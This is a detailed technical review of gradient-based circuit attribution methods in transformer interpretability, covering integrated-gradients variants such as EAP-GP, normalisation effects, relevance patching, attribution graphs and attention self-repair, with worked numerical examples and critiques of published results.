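The true change is 1 in every row. With five integration points, one edge scores seven times as high as another with the same effect, and this could easily change which edge ends up in the circuit. With 20 points the difference disappears, although the path is just as flat.

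It isn't clear how often such errors affect real circuits. Hanna and colleagues found little improvement beyond five points on the three tasks where they varied the number of points. This may be partly because they average scores over many prompts. If the steep part is equally likely to fall anywhere between two neighbouring points, scores that are too low and too high average out to the right value. The sampling error persists only if the steep part is in much the same place on every prompt, which could happen with prompts built from a template.

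### Flat outputs with large gradients

Image-model researchers had already blamed saturated stretches for poor attributions, but they used "saturated" in a different sense. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) called a stretch saturated if the model's output barely changed along it. For 2,500 ImageNet photographs and three classification networks, they split each path at the point where the logit of the labelled class had made 90% of its total change. On average, this point was 28% of the way along the path in Inception-v3, 38% in ResNet-50 and 49% in VGG-19.

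By completeness, the pixel scores from the rest of the path add up to only 10% of the change. Yet in absolute size they were larger than those from the first part, by a factor of 2.5 in Inception-v3 and 1.8 in the other two networks. This is possible because the output's slope along the path is a sum over all pixels, and large terms of opposite sign cancel. If two pixels each change by 1 and have gradients of 3 and −3, the output stays constant, but their scores are 3 and −3.

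So the saturated stretches in these networks add large scores to pixels that may not matter, whereas a stretch where the gradient is zero adds nothing to any score. The image results therefore don't support the claim about the IOI edge, even though both papers use the word "saturation". The error in the image results is closer to a false positive, while the claim about the edge concerns a false negative. Sampling is also unlikely to explain the image results, since Miglani and colleagues used 200 points per path.

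They addressed this by dropping the saturated part of the path. To test the change, they deleted pixels in order of score, once with the highest first and once with the lowest first, and measured the area between the two output curves. In Inception-v3, the area was 0.284 for the first part of the path, 0.249 for the whole path and 0.157 for the saturated part.

Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, replaced this cut-off with a continuous weight. They multiply the gradient at each point by the slope of the output along the path, so points where the output is constant contribute nothing. This weighting can break completeness, although they state that the method keeps the axioms of integrated gradients, including completeness, as long as the output never decreases. The pixel scores add up to the integral of the squared slope. For the sigmoid above, which never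 decreases, this integral is 40/6 = 6.67 instead of 1.

Their sampling method is more relevant to circuits. It first evaluates the output at evenly spaced points, then computes most of the gradients where the output rises fastest. With 50 steps, it produced attributions as good as those from 600 evenly spaced steps, but ordinary integrated gradients benefited only slightly. Their own method squares the slope, which concentrates the weight on a narrow part of the path, so it depends much more on sampling that part. The tests also used far more than five points.

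### Choosing the path from the model

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) uses a different path instead of reweighting a straight one. It starts from the baseline image and, at each step, moves only the pixels with the smallest absolute gradients, typically 10% of them, towards their values in the real image. The path ends when every pixel has reached its real value. Completeness still holds because the endpoints stay fixed and each gradient is multiplied by the step that its pixel takes at that point.

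The results depended on the images. The area under the ROC curve, measured against regions marked by people, rose from 0.655 to 0.712 for an Inception network on ImageNet but fell from 0.833 to 0.619 on 165 retina photographs for diagnosing an eye disease. Forcing the path back onto the straight line at 20 points raised the retina result to 0.863. An adaptive path can evidently give worse attributions if nothing limits its distance from the straight line, and Kapishnikov and colleagues note that a long detour is more likely to pass through inputs unlike anything in the training data.

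*IG2* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) constrains the path less and also uses the model to determine the endpoint. The method takes a reference image from another class, then changes the original image by gradient descent so that the network's internal representation of it approaches that of the reference. The resulting path, called GradPath, starts at the original image and moves in whichever direction changes the representation fastest, so it usually leaves a saturated region quickly.

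For example, let y = max(x₁, x₂ − 1), with an input of (3, 3) and a reference of (0, 0). On the straight path x₁ is always the larger term, so x₁ gets the whole score and x₂ gets zero. But setting x₁ alone to 0 lowers y only from 3 to 2, because x₂ − 1 is then the larger term. GradPath lowers x₁ until the two terms are equal and then lowers both, ending near (0, 1), so x₂ gets part of the score. Here x₂ acts like a backup head, and GradPath detects the backup that the straight path misses.

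### EAP-GP step by step

EAP-GP uses a path with the same name and nearly the same update rule, although the preprint doesn't cite *IG2*. Let u be a node's clean output, u′ its corrupted output, and G(s) the model's output when the node's value is s. To score an edge from this node to node v, Zhang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Start at the clean value, γ₀ = u.
2. Measure the squared distance ‖G(γ) − G(u′)‖² between the current output and the one with the corrupted value.
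3. Compute the gradient of this distance with respect to γ, and divide it by its own length.
4. Subtract the result from γ to get the next point.
5. Repeat for k steps, with k = 5 in the main experiments.
6. At each point, compute gⱼ(v), the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input, and average these gradients.

The score is

score(u → v) = (u − u′) · (1/k) Σⱼ gⱼ(v), for j = 1 to k.

After that, the edges go through the selection, pruning and faithfulness test that EAP-IG uses.

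Step 3 makes every step along the path exactly 1 unit long, whatever the distance between u and u′. Zhang and colleagues describe the path as ending at the corrupted activation, but the procedure doesn't ensure that. Five steps can't reach a corrupted value 20 units away, and the first step overshoots a value only half a unit away. The path can also end at a different activation, because gradient descent only optimizes for matching the model's output, and many different activations may produce a similar output.

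Suppose the activation is a single number with a clean value of 3.5 and a corrupted value of 0, and the output equals the activation. The path moves in steps of 1 to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, then alternates between −0.5 and 0.5 indefinitely. With five steps, three of the five points are at 0.5 or −0.5. With 20 steps, 18 of them are. Adding steps makes this path longer and gives more weight to the area around its end, whereas adding points to a straight path samples the same path more finely.

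The original zero-gradient problem can also return at the start of the path. For the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with a clean value of 2, the output doesn't respond to small changes in x, so the distance in step 2 has a gradient of zero. The gradient can't be divided by its length, so the path has no direction. In a trained network the gradient is rarely exactly zero, but even a very small gradient determines the direction of a full-length step.

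The formula multiplies gradients from a curved path by the straight-line difference u − u′. For example, if F = x²y and the path raises y from 0 to 1 and then x from 0 to 1, the output rises by 1. A proper path integral multiplies each gradient by the step taken at that point. It gives y a score of 0, because x is still 0 while y moves, and x a score of 1. Averaging each gradient over the whole path and multiplying by the total change in that input gives x a score of ½ and y a score of ⅙. These sum to ⅔ rather than 1, so completeness fails.

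Zhuo and Ge avoid this by multiplying each gradient by the actual step and using the path's endpoint as the baseline. Their scores therefore add up to the difference in output between the original image and that endpoint, apart from sampling error. Zhuo and Ge can also adjust the step size.

EAP-IG doesn't satisfy completeness for internal edges either, and a circuit search needs only a good ranking. Still, the hybrid formula makes it hard to say what an EAP-GP score measures. If the path avoids flat regions, multiplying its gradients by the full difference tends to exaggerate the effect, as in the first example, where leaving out the flat parts gave 1.67 instead of 1.

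The run times suggest that the software builds one path per prompt, presumably by changing the token embeddings. GPT-2 small has 157 nodes that send output to others, and building a separate path for each would take hundreds of times as long as EAP-IG. EAP-GP took only 4.7 times as long on IOI. If it does build one path per prompt, the two methods differ in which embeddings they can change, as well as in the shape of the path. The clean and corrupted IOI prompts differ only in the second "John", so EAP-IG changes only the vector at that position. Gradient descent can change every token's embedding, including that of "Mary", which is the same in both prompts.

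### Results on GPT-2

Zhang and colleagues tested the three methods on the six tasks that Hanna and colleagues had used. Their main comparison is for circuits in GPT-2 small that leave out 97.5% of the edges and keep about 812:

| Method | IOI faithfulness | Greater-Than faithfulness | IOI run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 s |

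They attribute the longer run time partly to the extra forward and backward pass that each step of the path requires. The extra passes would roughly double the time, so they don't explain the whole increase.

Zhang and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS 2025 under an abstract that matches the preprint's, including the claim of "improvements up to 17.7%". This figure is the IOI difference in percentage points. It comes from the most favourable of the seven circuit sizes in the preprint's full results for that task:

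| Edges kept (approx.) | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 | 0.0% | 25.5% | 29.2% |
| 325 | 0.1% | 42.5% | 41.1% |
| 422 | 35.4% | 45.1% | 44.8% |
| 520 | 53.1% | 49.7% | 59.9% |
| 617 | 50.2% | 65.1% | 65.2% |
| 715 | 47.6% | 66.2% | 73.5% |
| 812 | 56.9% | 62.5% | 80.1% |

EAP-GP leads EAP-IG by 5.3 points on average, though the two are nearly equal at three of the seven circuit sizes. Part of the gap at 812 edges arises because EAP-IG's circuit is worse at that size than at 715 edges. The preprint's text states that EAP-GP's advantage on IOI increases as circuits get smaller, but in these figures it tends to decrease.

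In the full results for Greater-Than, EAP-IG scores 99.5% and EAP-GP 99.0% at the same size, which reverses their order in the main comparison. The preprint doesn't explain the discrepancy and reports no error bars. Since values for the same setting differ by almost two points, differences of that size mean little.

The evidence from subject-verb agreement and Hypernymy is stronger. EAP-GP outscored EAP-IG at all seven circuit sizes on both tasks. The largest gap was 22.8 points, on agreement with 325 edges, where EAP-GP scored 36.7% and EAP-IG scored 13.8%. These results are hard to compare with earlier ones. Plain EAP reached 75.9% on agreement with 812 edges here, whereas Hanna and colleagues found its circuits completely unfaithful below 1,000 edges. The two papers use different example prompts, which may partly explain the discrepancy.

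In larger models the advantage mostly shrinks. The next table gives the faithfulness of EAP-IG and then EAP-GP for circuits that keep about 2.5% of the edges:

| Task | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 62.5 → 80.1 | 69.5 → 72.9 | 81.3 → 83.0 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 84.6 → 96.1 | 98.8 → 98.4 | 99.0 → 98.6 |
| Hypernymy | 55.6 → 67.2 | 69.9 → 79.6 | 88.7 → 93.6 |
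| Capital-Country | 91.6 → 93.7 | 84.2 → 87.4 | 89.3 → 92.4 |
| Gender-Bias | 91.0 → 91.1 | 91.4 → 92.9 | 100 → 100 |
| Greater-Than | 99.5 → 99.0 | 94.0 → 97.9 | 98.6 → 99.1 |

On IOI, EAP-GP's lead falls from 17.6 points in GPT-2 small to 1.6 in GPT-2 XL. Many scores in the larger models are close to 100%, which leaves little room for improvement, but the IOI scores are not. Circuits with the same percentage of edges also differ greatly in size between models, and 2.4% of GPT-2 XL's edges is more than 50,000. EAP-GP kept a clear lead in all three models only on Hypernymy, where it was still 14 points ahead with 0.8% of GPT-2 XL's edges.

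Zhang and colleagues also checked how well each method recovered the circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. On Greater-Than, EAP-GP had higher precision and recall than the other two methods for both nodes and edges. On IOI, where EAP-GP gained most in faithfulness, the three methods followed similar curves, with EAP-GP worse at low recall and slightly better only at higher recall. Zhang and colleagues point out that the role of the MLPs in the published IOI circuit is ambiguous, which makes the IOI comparison less reliable.

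The EAP-GP experiments varied the number of steps from 3 to 20 on IOI and Gender-Bias. Four or five steps were enough for faithful circuits, and in some cases more than five made the circuits worse. One explanation the paper gives is that selecting edges by absolute score lets in some that harm performance. The other is that the gradient shrinks near the corrupted input, so dividing by its length makes the steps grow and the path oscillate. Oscillation is plausible, but the steps can't grow, because each has a length of 1. They are too long once the path is close to its target, as in the example that alternates between 0.5 and −0.5. That would also explain why extra steps hurt EAP-GP but extra points didn't hurt EAP-IG in the same way.

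### Separating the path from the sampling

The preprint compares EAP-GP only with five-point EAP-IG, so the gain could come from the curved path or from using too few points on the straight one. The simplest control is to run EAP-IG with more points on the same prompts. In the time EAP-GP takes on IOI, EAP-IG could use about 23 points. If its faithfulness at 812 edges then rose from 62% to around 80%, coarse sampling would explain the gain, and researchers could get the same benefit without GradPath. If it stayed near 62% even with 50 points, the straight path itself would be limiting faithfulness. Earlier results from Hanna and colleagues make this second outcome seem more likely, but it still wouldn't show that EAP-GP improves faithfulness by avoiding flat regions. The curved path might instead reveal backup heads, as in the max example, or benefit from changing tokens that the straight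 path leaves alone.

A second control would keep GradPath five units long and divide it into 5, 10 or 25 steps. This would show whether the decline beyond five steps comes from the path's greater length.

The weighting should be tested separately. Each run along the path already computes every node's output, so the software could multiply each gradient by the change in that output since the previous point instead of by u − u′. This would require no additional passes and would also work for EAP-IG. In the earlier example, where u = x² and the metric is u², this weighting gives the correct score of 1 in the limit of many points, while unmodified EAP-IG gives ⅔.

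None of these tests would show whether edges with long flat stretches get scores that are too low. Testing that would require measuring how much of the path is flat for a sample of edges, patching each edge, and comparing the true effects with the scores from 5 and 50 points.

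## Normalisation layers and methods that hold them constant

A transformer rescales the residual stream before every attention block and MLP, and again before the logits. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. With either method, a component's share of the normalised vector depends on the size of everything else in the residual stream. If one component dominates, the normalised vector hardly responds to small changes in it, so its gradient is close to zero.

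EAP-IG and EAP-GP deal with flat spots by taking the gradient at several points. Relevance patching and Anthropic's attribution graphs use only one point, but hold the normalisation divisor constant in the backward pass.

### A component that dominates the sum

Suppose the stream has two entries, x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 1, and normalisation divides by the length of the vector, 10.05. The first normalised entry is

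f = x₁ / √(x₁² + x₂²) = 0.995.

Removing x₁ takes f to 0, an effect of −0.995. The gradient of f with respect to x₁ is x₂² / (x₁² + x₂²)^1.5 = 0.000985, so multiplying it by the change in x₁ gives −10 × 0.000985 = −0.0099, or 1% of the true effect. Averaging the gradient along a path helps only if some points fall where x₁ is small. Five evenly spaced points, placed as in EAP-IG, give an estimate of −0.22, and 20 points give −0.75.

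Nanda explained the general case by splitting a patch into a part parallel to the residual stream and a part perpendicular to it. Lengthening a vector doesn't change its direction, so the derivative of the normalised vector is zero for the parallel part. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two vectors are nearly perpendicular unless they are correlated, so the zero derivative matters little for a typical head output, but a patch that replaces the whole stream can have a large parallel part. Nanda had expected the estimates for such patches to be almost exact near the last layer, where little remains except a linear map to the logits, and was surprised that normalisation made them so poor.

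To calculate the size of this error, suppose a patch replaces the final stream with one of the same length, and let c be the cosine of the angle between the two. If the logit difference is m before the patch and m′ after it, the true effect is m′ − m. The derivative removes the part of the new stream that is parallel to the old one, so the estimate is m′ − c × m (ignoring bias terms). With the IOI averages of 3.80 for m and 0.03 for m′, the true effect is −3.77, but the estimate is −3.39 if c is 0.9 and −1.87 if c is 0.5. Holding the divisor constant gives exactly −3.77, because the length doesn't change.

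### Compensation in the real model

A small gradient can be accurate, because normalisation also reduces the real effect of a patch. For example, if x₁ falls from 10 to 5, f only falls from 0.995 to 0.981.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this kind of compensation for individual attention heads. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. They replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the direct effect. If the direct effect falls by 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

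For a head with nothing after it except the final normalisation, they derived

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect,

where S and S′ are the divisors before and after the replacement. Suppose the logit is 15, the direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% drop in the divisor has cancelled more than half of the loss by amplifying everything else in the stream.

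The divisor usually drops when a head's output is replaced, because the original output tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the stream and the replacement doesn't. Rushing and Nanda tested this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of a million tokens where the head had its largest direct effects. The divisor dropped on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with outputs from other text, on 99% with its average output, and on all of them with zeros. They estimated that normalisation accounts for possibly 30% of the self-repair of direct effects.

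Activation patching includes this compensation, so a method that ignores it may estimate patching effects less accurately. Such a method may still be better for measuring what a head contributes before the rest of the model adjusts.

### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, kept the formula for attribution patching but replaced the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that Hao had tested on LSTMs. The coefficient comes from a backward pass with altered rules:

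| Layer | Rule | Models that used it |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | hold the divisor constant | all |
| Activation function (GELU or SiLU) | write it as x times a factor, and hold the factor constant | all |
| Linear map | use the ordinary gradient | all |
| Multiplicative gate | halve the gradient | Qwen2, Gemma 2 |
| Attention | hold the attention weights constant | none |

LRP is designed so that the scores at each layer add up to the output they explain, a property called conservation. The ordinary gradient breaks conservation at a normalisation layer. In the two-entry example, gradient times input is 0.0099 for x₁ and −0.0099 for x₂, which add up to zero even though f is 0.995. With a constant divisor, x₁ gets 0.995 and x₂ gets 0.

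The normalisation and attention rules come from 2022 work on transformers by Ali and colleagues. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and didn't pass relevance through the MLPs' activation functions. AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) has its own rules for attention. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes how to run AttnLRP as a single backward pass with altered local derivatives.

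AttnLRP also divides the gradient of a product by the number of factors. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why with the product of 4x and 5x at x = 3. Setting x to 0 lowers the product by 180, but the gradient predicts a drop of 360 because it counts the change in x once through each factor. Halving the gradient gives the correct 180. But if x falls to 2 instead, the product drops by 100, while the full gradient predicts 120 and the halved gradient predicts only 60.

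The rule for activation functions has the same limitation. GELU is x × Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and its slope is almost zero at x = −0.75. Moving x from there to 0 raises the output by 0.17. The gradient predicts almost no change, while the rule uses Φ(−0.75) = 0.227 as the slope and correctly predicts 0.17. But at x = −3, Φ is only 0.001. If a patch moves x from −3 to 1, the output rises by 0.85, and the rule predicts 0.005. So RelP can still miss a neuron that is off in the clean run and on in the corrupted one. DeepLIFT would avoid this error if the corrupted run were its reference, because its slope depends on the values of x in both runs.

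### How well RelP matches activation patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models. The corrupted prompts swapped the two names, and the metric was the logit difference. The table gives the Pearson correlation with the true effects, first for attribution patching and then for RelP:

| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
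|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.55 → 0.99 | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 → 0.97 | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 |
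| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 |

RelP was better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The biggest gains were for MLP outputs and the residual stream, where Nanda had reported the worst errors. RelP takes the same three passes as attribution patching, but it also requires choosing suitable rules for each architecture.

These gains are consistent with normalisation causing much of the error, but they don't establish it, because the experiments changed the rules for normalisation and activation functions together. Testing each rule alone would separate their effects. Pearson correlation also ignores the scale of the estimates. RelP's correlations were lowest in Qwen2-7B, by far the largest model, where the best was 0.62.

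The RelP experiments didn't score queries or keys, where saturated attention causes false negatives. RelP left the softmax gradient unchanged in these experiments, so there is no reason to expect it to correct those false negatives.

In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for subject-verb agreement circuits in Pythia-70M, using the sparse autoencoder features from Marks and colleagues. RelP's feature circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and its neuron circuits were more faithful. However, the evaluation left out the first third of each circuit because early components often respond to specific words. Marks and colleagues had found that attribution patching was least accurate in the early layers of this model, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether RelP corrects those errors.

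### Attribution graphs with frozen attention

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) holds the attention weights constant as well as the divisors. The method first trains a cross-layer transcoder, a network that reproduces the MLPs' outputs using features that are mostly inactive at any one token. For a given prompt, it replaces the MLPs with these features and adds the remaining error back in, so that every activation and logit matches the original model. The result is an attribution graph whose nodes are mainly active features, input tokens and possible outputs.

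An edge's weight is the source feature's activation multiplied by a fixed coefficient. The transcoder bypasses the nonlinearity inside the MLPs, and everything else between two features is now just additions and multiplications by constants. If a source has activation 2 and the coefficient is 0.5, it adds 1 to the target's input, and removing it takes away exactly 1. The slope is 0.5 at every activation, so this part of the computation can't saturate. The weights of all the edges into a feature add up to its input.

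Each feature still has a threshold below which it is inactive. Suppose one source adds 3 to a feature's input and another subtracts 5. The input is −2, so the feature is off and doesn't appear in the graph by default. Without the second source, the feature could turn on. Ameisen and colleagues found a case like this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for known people and facts suppress "can't answer" features. They identified the suppressed features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

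Freezing attention is a bigger problem, because queries and keys can then have no effect at all. In the earlier example of saturated attention, patching a key lowered the metric by 1.76, attribution patching estimated a change of −0.04, and freezing attention gives exactly 0. In GPT-2 small, all 20,880 edges into queries and keys would score zero. A graph for the IOI task could show the name mover heads copying "Mary", but not the S-inhibition heads steering them away from "John".

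Ameisen and colleagues give an example with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because an attention head attends to the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but doesn't explain why the head attended to that word. In another example, the model correctly chooses 1945 from three options as the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature active after "(B)", but doesn't explain how the model identified this option as correct. Ameisen and colleagues wrote that this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

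They suggested explaining attention scores with pairs of features. If a query and a key are each a sum of feature contributions, their raw score is a sum over every pair of a query feature and a key feature. With about 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for one score in one head. This method would also explain only the raw score, since the softmax still determines how much that score changes the attention weight. Edin and colleagues instead hold only the divisors constant and backpropagate through the attention weights with a modified softmax gradient.

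### Checking the scores by intervention

A backward pass with constant divisors no longer computes the derivative of the actual model. Whether it gives a better estimate depends on the patch, as the two-entry example shows:

| Output | Change in x₁ | True effect | Ordinary gradient | Constant divisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first entry | 10 to 0 | −0.995 | −0.010 | −0.995 |
| first entry | 10 to −10 | −1.990 | −0.020 | −1.990 |
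| first entry | 10 to 5 | −0.014 | −0.005 | −0.498 |
| second entry | 10 to 0 | +0.900 | +0.099 | 0 |

The constant divisor works well in the second row because the vector's length doesn't change. Swapping two names in an IOI prompt probably also leaves the stream's length about the same, which would favour RelP. In the third row, the estimate is over 30 times too large. In the last row, removing x₁ amplifies x₂, and an estimate with a constant divisor doesn't include this effect.

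Nanda thought that holding the divisors constant was justified if the model doesn't use normalisation for computation, and "pretty broken" if it does. Some evidence suggests that models do use it. Heimersheim and Turner, cited by Ameisen and colleagues, found that the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer in several model families. They conjectured that this lets a model fade out old information by adding new information at a larger scale. A backward pass with constant divisors can't detect this, because only the growing divisor shrinks the old information.

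Taking more points along a path doesn't fix a modified gradient either. Integrated gradients recovers the full change in the output only because it integrates the true gradient. If we treat the divisor as constant when computing the gradient at each point as x₁ moves from 10 to 0, the estimated effect converges to −3.00 instead of the true −0.995.

These scores therefore need checking against interventions in the unmodified model. The RelP comparison did this with activation patching, which let the attention weights and divisors respond. Ameisen and colleagues also tested their graphs by changing features in the original model, but kept its attention weights fixed. They acknowledged that doing so nearly guarantees agreement for direct edges, so the test is mainly informative about whether effects continue along longer paths. Across 20 prompts, a feature's influence on later features in the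 graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing that feature.

Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the original model and the frozen one and compared the results. One layer later, the resulting changes in activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences between the models grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. They suspected that the missing normalisation was the reason. Repeating the comparison with the divisors in the frozen model allowed to respond would test this.

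## Redundant attention positions in recent language models

Freezing attention gives every query and key an attribution score of zero. Edin and colleagues instead keep the gradient through attention but compute it differently. They found that the ordinary gradient nearly vanishes when a head draws the same information from several positions. Suppose a passage names a city twice and a head copies the name from both mentions. If the raw attention score for one mention drops, the softmax shifts weight to the other, which has almost the same value vector, so the head's output hardly changes. They call this effect attention self-repair. They published their method, gradient interaction modifications (GIM), in 2025 and revised the paper in 2026.

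Patching either mention alone would also have almost no effect, so whether the near-zero score is an error depends on what the score is meant to estimate.

### Why the gradient cancels

For one query, let aⱼ be the raw score for position j, sⱼ the attention weight after the softmax, and gⱼ the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight. We can call gⱼ the position's contribution, since it measures how much the metric increases per unit of weight on that position.

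Raising aⱼ changes the weight on position j at a rate of sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) and the weight on every other position k at a rate of −sⱼsₖ. By the chain rule,

∂M/∂aⱼ = sⱼ(1 − sⱼ)gⱼ − Σₖ≠ⱼ sⱼsₖgₖ.

The weights sum to one, so 1 − sⱼ is the sum of the other weights, and

∂M/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ).

The contributions enter this formula only as differences. Edin and colleagues' proposition assumes that all positions with non-negligible weight contribute equally, so gⱼ − gₖ is zero for any two of them. For any other position, sₖ is tiny. The gradient with respect to every raw score is therefore close to zero, even if the head as a whole matters a lot.

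For example, let the weights be 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and the contributions 1, 1 and 0. The gradient for the first score is

0.495 × (0.495 × 0 + 0.01 × 1) = 0.005.

The head adds 0.99 to the metric. If we remove both main positions, all the attention weight goes to the third position and the head adds nothing.

### GIM's three changes

The first change, temperature-adjusted softmax gradients, applies only to the backward pass. The model runs normally, but the gradient formula uses the weights that the softmax would give if all raw scores were divided by a temperature of 2. This is the same as taking the square root of each weight and rescaling the results to sum to one. In the example, the weights become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, so the gradient for the first score is 0.467 × 0.066 = 0.031, about six times as large. (The exact derivative of a softmax with temperature 2 includes another factor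 of ½, which would make it 0.015.)

The higher temperature works by giving more weight to positions with different contributions. However, it affects other attention patterns too:

| Attention weights | Contributions | Ordinary gradient, first score | Gradient at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.495, 0.495, 0.01 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.005 | 0.031 |
| 0.495, 0.495, and 100 positions at 0.0001 | 1, 1, then 0 | 0.005 | 0.121 |
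| 0.99, 0.01 | 1, 0 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.5, and 100 positions at 0.005 | 1, then 0 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

In the second row, the same small weight is spread over 100 positions, as it might be in a longer prompt. Removing the two main positions still causes a drop of 0.99, but the adjusted gradient is four times as large as in the first row. The third row has no redundancy, only the saturated attention that Kramár and colleagues studied, and its gradient rises by a factor of eight. In the last row, the gradient falls to a third. So a higher score at temperature 2 doesn't by itself indicate self-repair.

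GIM also holds the normalisation divisors constant, as relevance patching does, and halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two values that both depend on the input. In the earlier example, the product of 4x and 5x at x = 3, halving the gradient corrected the predicted drop from 360 to 180.

Halving the gradient is only right if both factors respond. At x = 3 the factors are 12 and 15. Removing a component that feeds only the first lowers the product by 180, which the ordinary gradient predicts exactly, while the halved gradient predicts 90. Halving also reduces scores more along routes with more multiplications. If GIM applies it both where queries meet keys and where attention weights meet values, query and key scores are quartered, while value vector scores are only halved. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by 2 is an oversimplification.

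### Looking for self-repair in real models

To check that the cancellation occurs in practice, Edin and colleagues searched open models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families, all from 2024. For each attention-weight vector, meaning the weights that one query in one head gives to all positions, they:

1. kept the positions whose weight was above a small threshold;
2. discarded the vector if fewer than two positions remained;
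3. divided the standard deviation of the remaining contributions by their mean;
4. counted the vector as self-repair if this ratio was below 0.1.

They found between 65 and 1,200 instances per input. Llama-3.2 1B has 16 layers of 32 heads, so a 200-token prompt produces 102,400 attention-weight vectors. If the search covered all of them, 1,200 instances would be just over 1%. These instances could still matter if the affected heads are important, but the count doesn't show whether they are.

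The ratio measures similarity relative to the size of the contributions. Two positions with equal weights and contributions of 10 and 11 have a ratio of 0.05 and pass the test, although the gradient for the first score is −0.25. Contributions of 0.1 and 0.2 have a ratio of 0.33 and fail, although the gradient is only −0.025. The ratio is therefore reasonable for finding gradients that are small compared with the joint effect, but it doesn't select the smallest gradients. As written, the rule also accepts every vector with a negative mean contribution, because the ratio is then below zero. The software presumably uses the absolute value.

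Edin and colleagues then took pairs of attention scores from these vectors and removed the two scores in each pair separately and together. If the positions didn't interact, the separate effects would add up to the joint effect. In Llama-3.2 1B, the joint effect was often much larger than the sum, as expected under self-repair. Their adjusted gradient scored the pairs with the strongest self-repair higher than the ordinary gradient did. The other models showed similar patterns. So did groups of three scores, for which the adjusted gradient was closer to the joint effect than either the ordinary gradient or the sum of separate effects.

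The choice of 0.1 made little difference. Raising the limit to 0.2 yielded more instances, but the additional ones had weaker self-repair. The results are good evidence that redundant positions exist and that gradients underestimate their joint effect, but weaker evidence that these positions account for much of the error in circuits, because the test selects cases where the cancellation should be strongest.

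### How much the temperature change helps

Edin and colleagues tested combinations of the three changes by scoring input tokens on six text-classification datasets and measuring the scores' comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output after removing the highest-scoring tokens, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those tokens, so lower is better.

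The next table averages comprehensiveness over five models on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against evidence:

| Version | Average comprehensiveness |
|---|---|
| All three changes | 0.60 |
| Without the temperature change | 0.61 |
| Without constant normalisation | 0.50 |
| Without halving | 0.35 |
| None of the changes | 0.37 |

Removing the temperature change slightly improves the average, while removing either of the other two changes makes it clearly worse. The improvement comes from one model, Qwen-2.5 1.5B, whose score rises from 0.51 to 0.62. The average for the other four models falls by about 0.015.

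The temperature change raises average comprehensiveness by about 0.02 on film reviews and tweets, and makes no difference on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. Average sufficiency changes noticeably only on film reviews, where it falls from 0.26 to 0.22, which is an improvement. These differences are small. In a related comparison that applied one change at a time, the standard deviations were mostly between 0.05 and 0.2.

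The temperature change on its own lowered average comprehensiveness on FEVER from 0.37 to 0.33. Edin and colleagues take such results as evidence that the changes work best together. They report that adding the temperature change to the other two helped most models, particularly Gemma-2 2B and the Llama models. They couldn't explain why it hurt Qwen-2.5 1.5B, though they noted that this model's gradients were about a hundred times larger than the others'.

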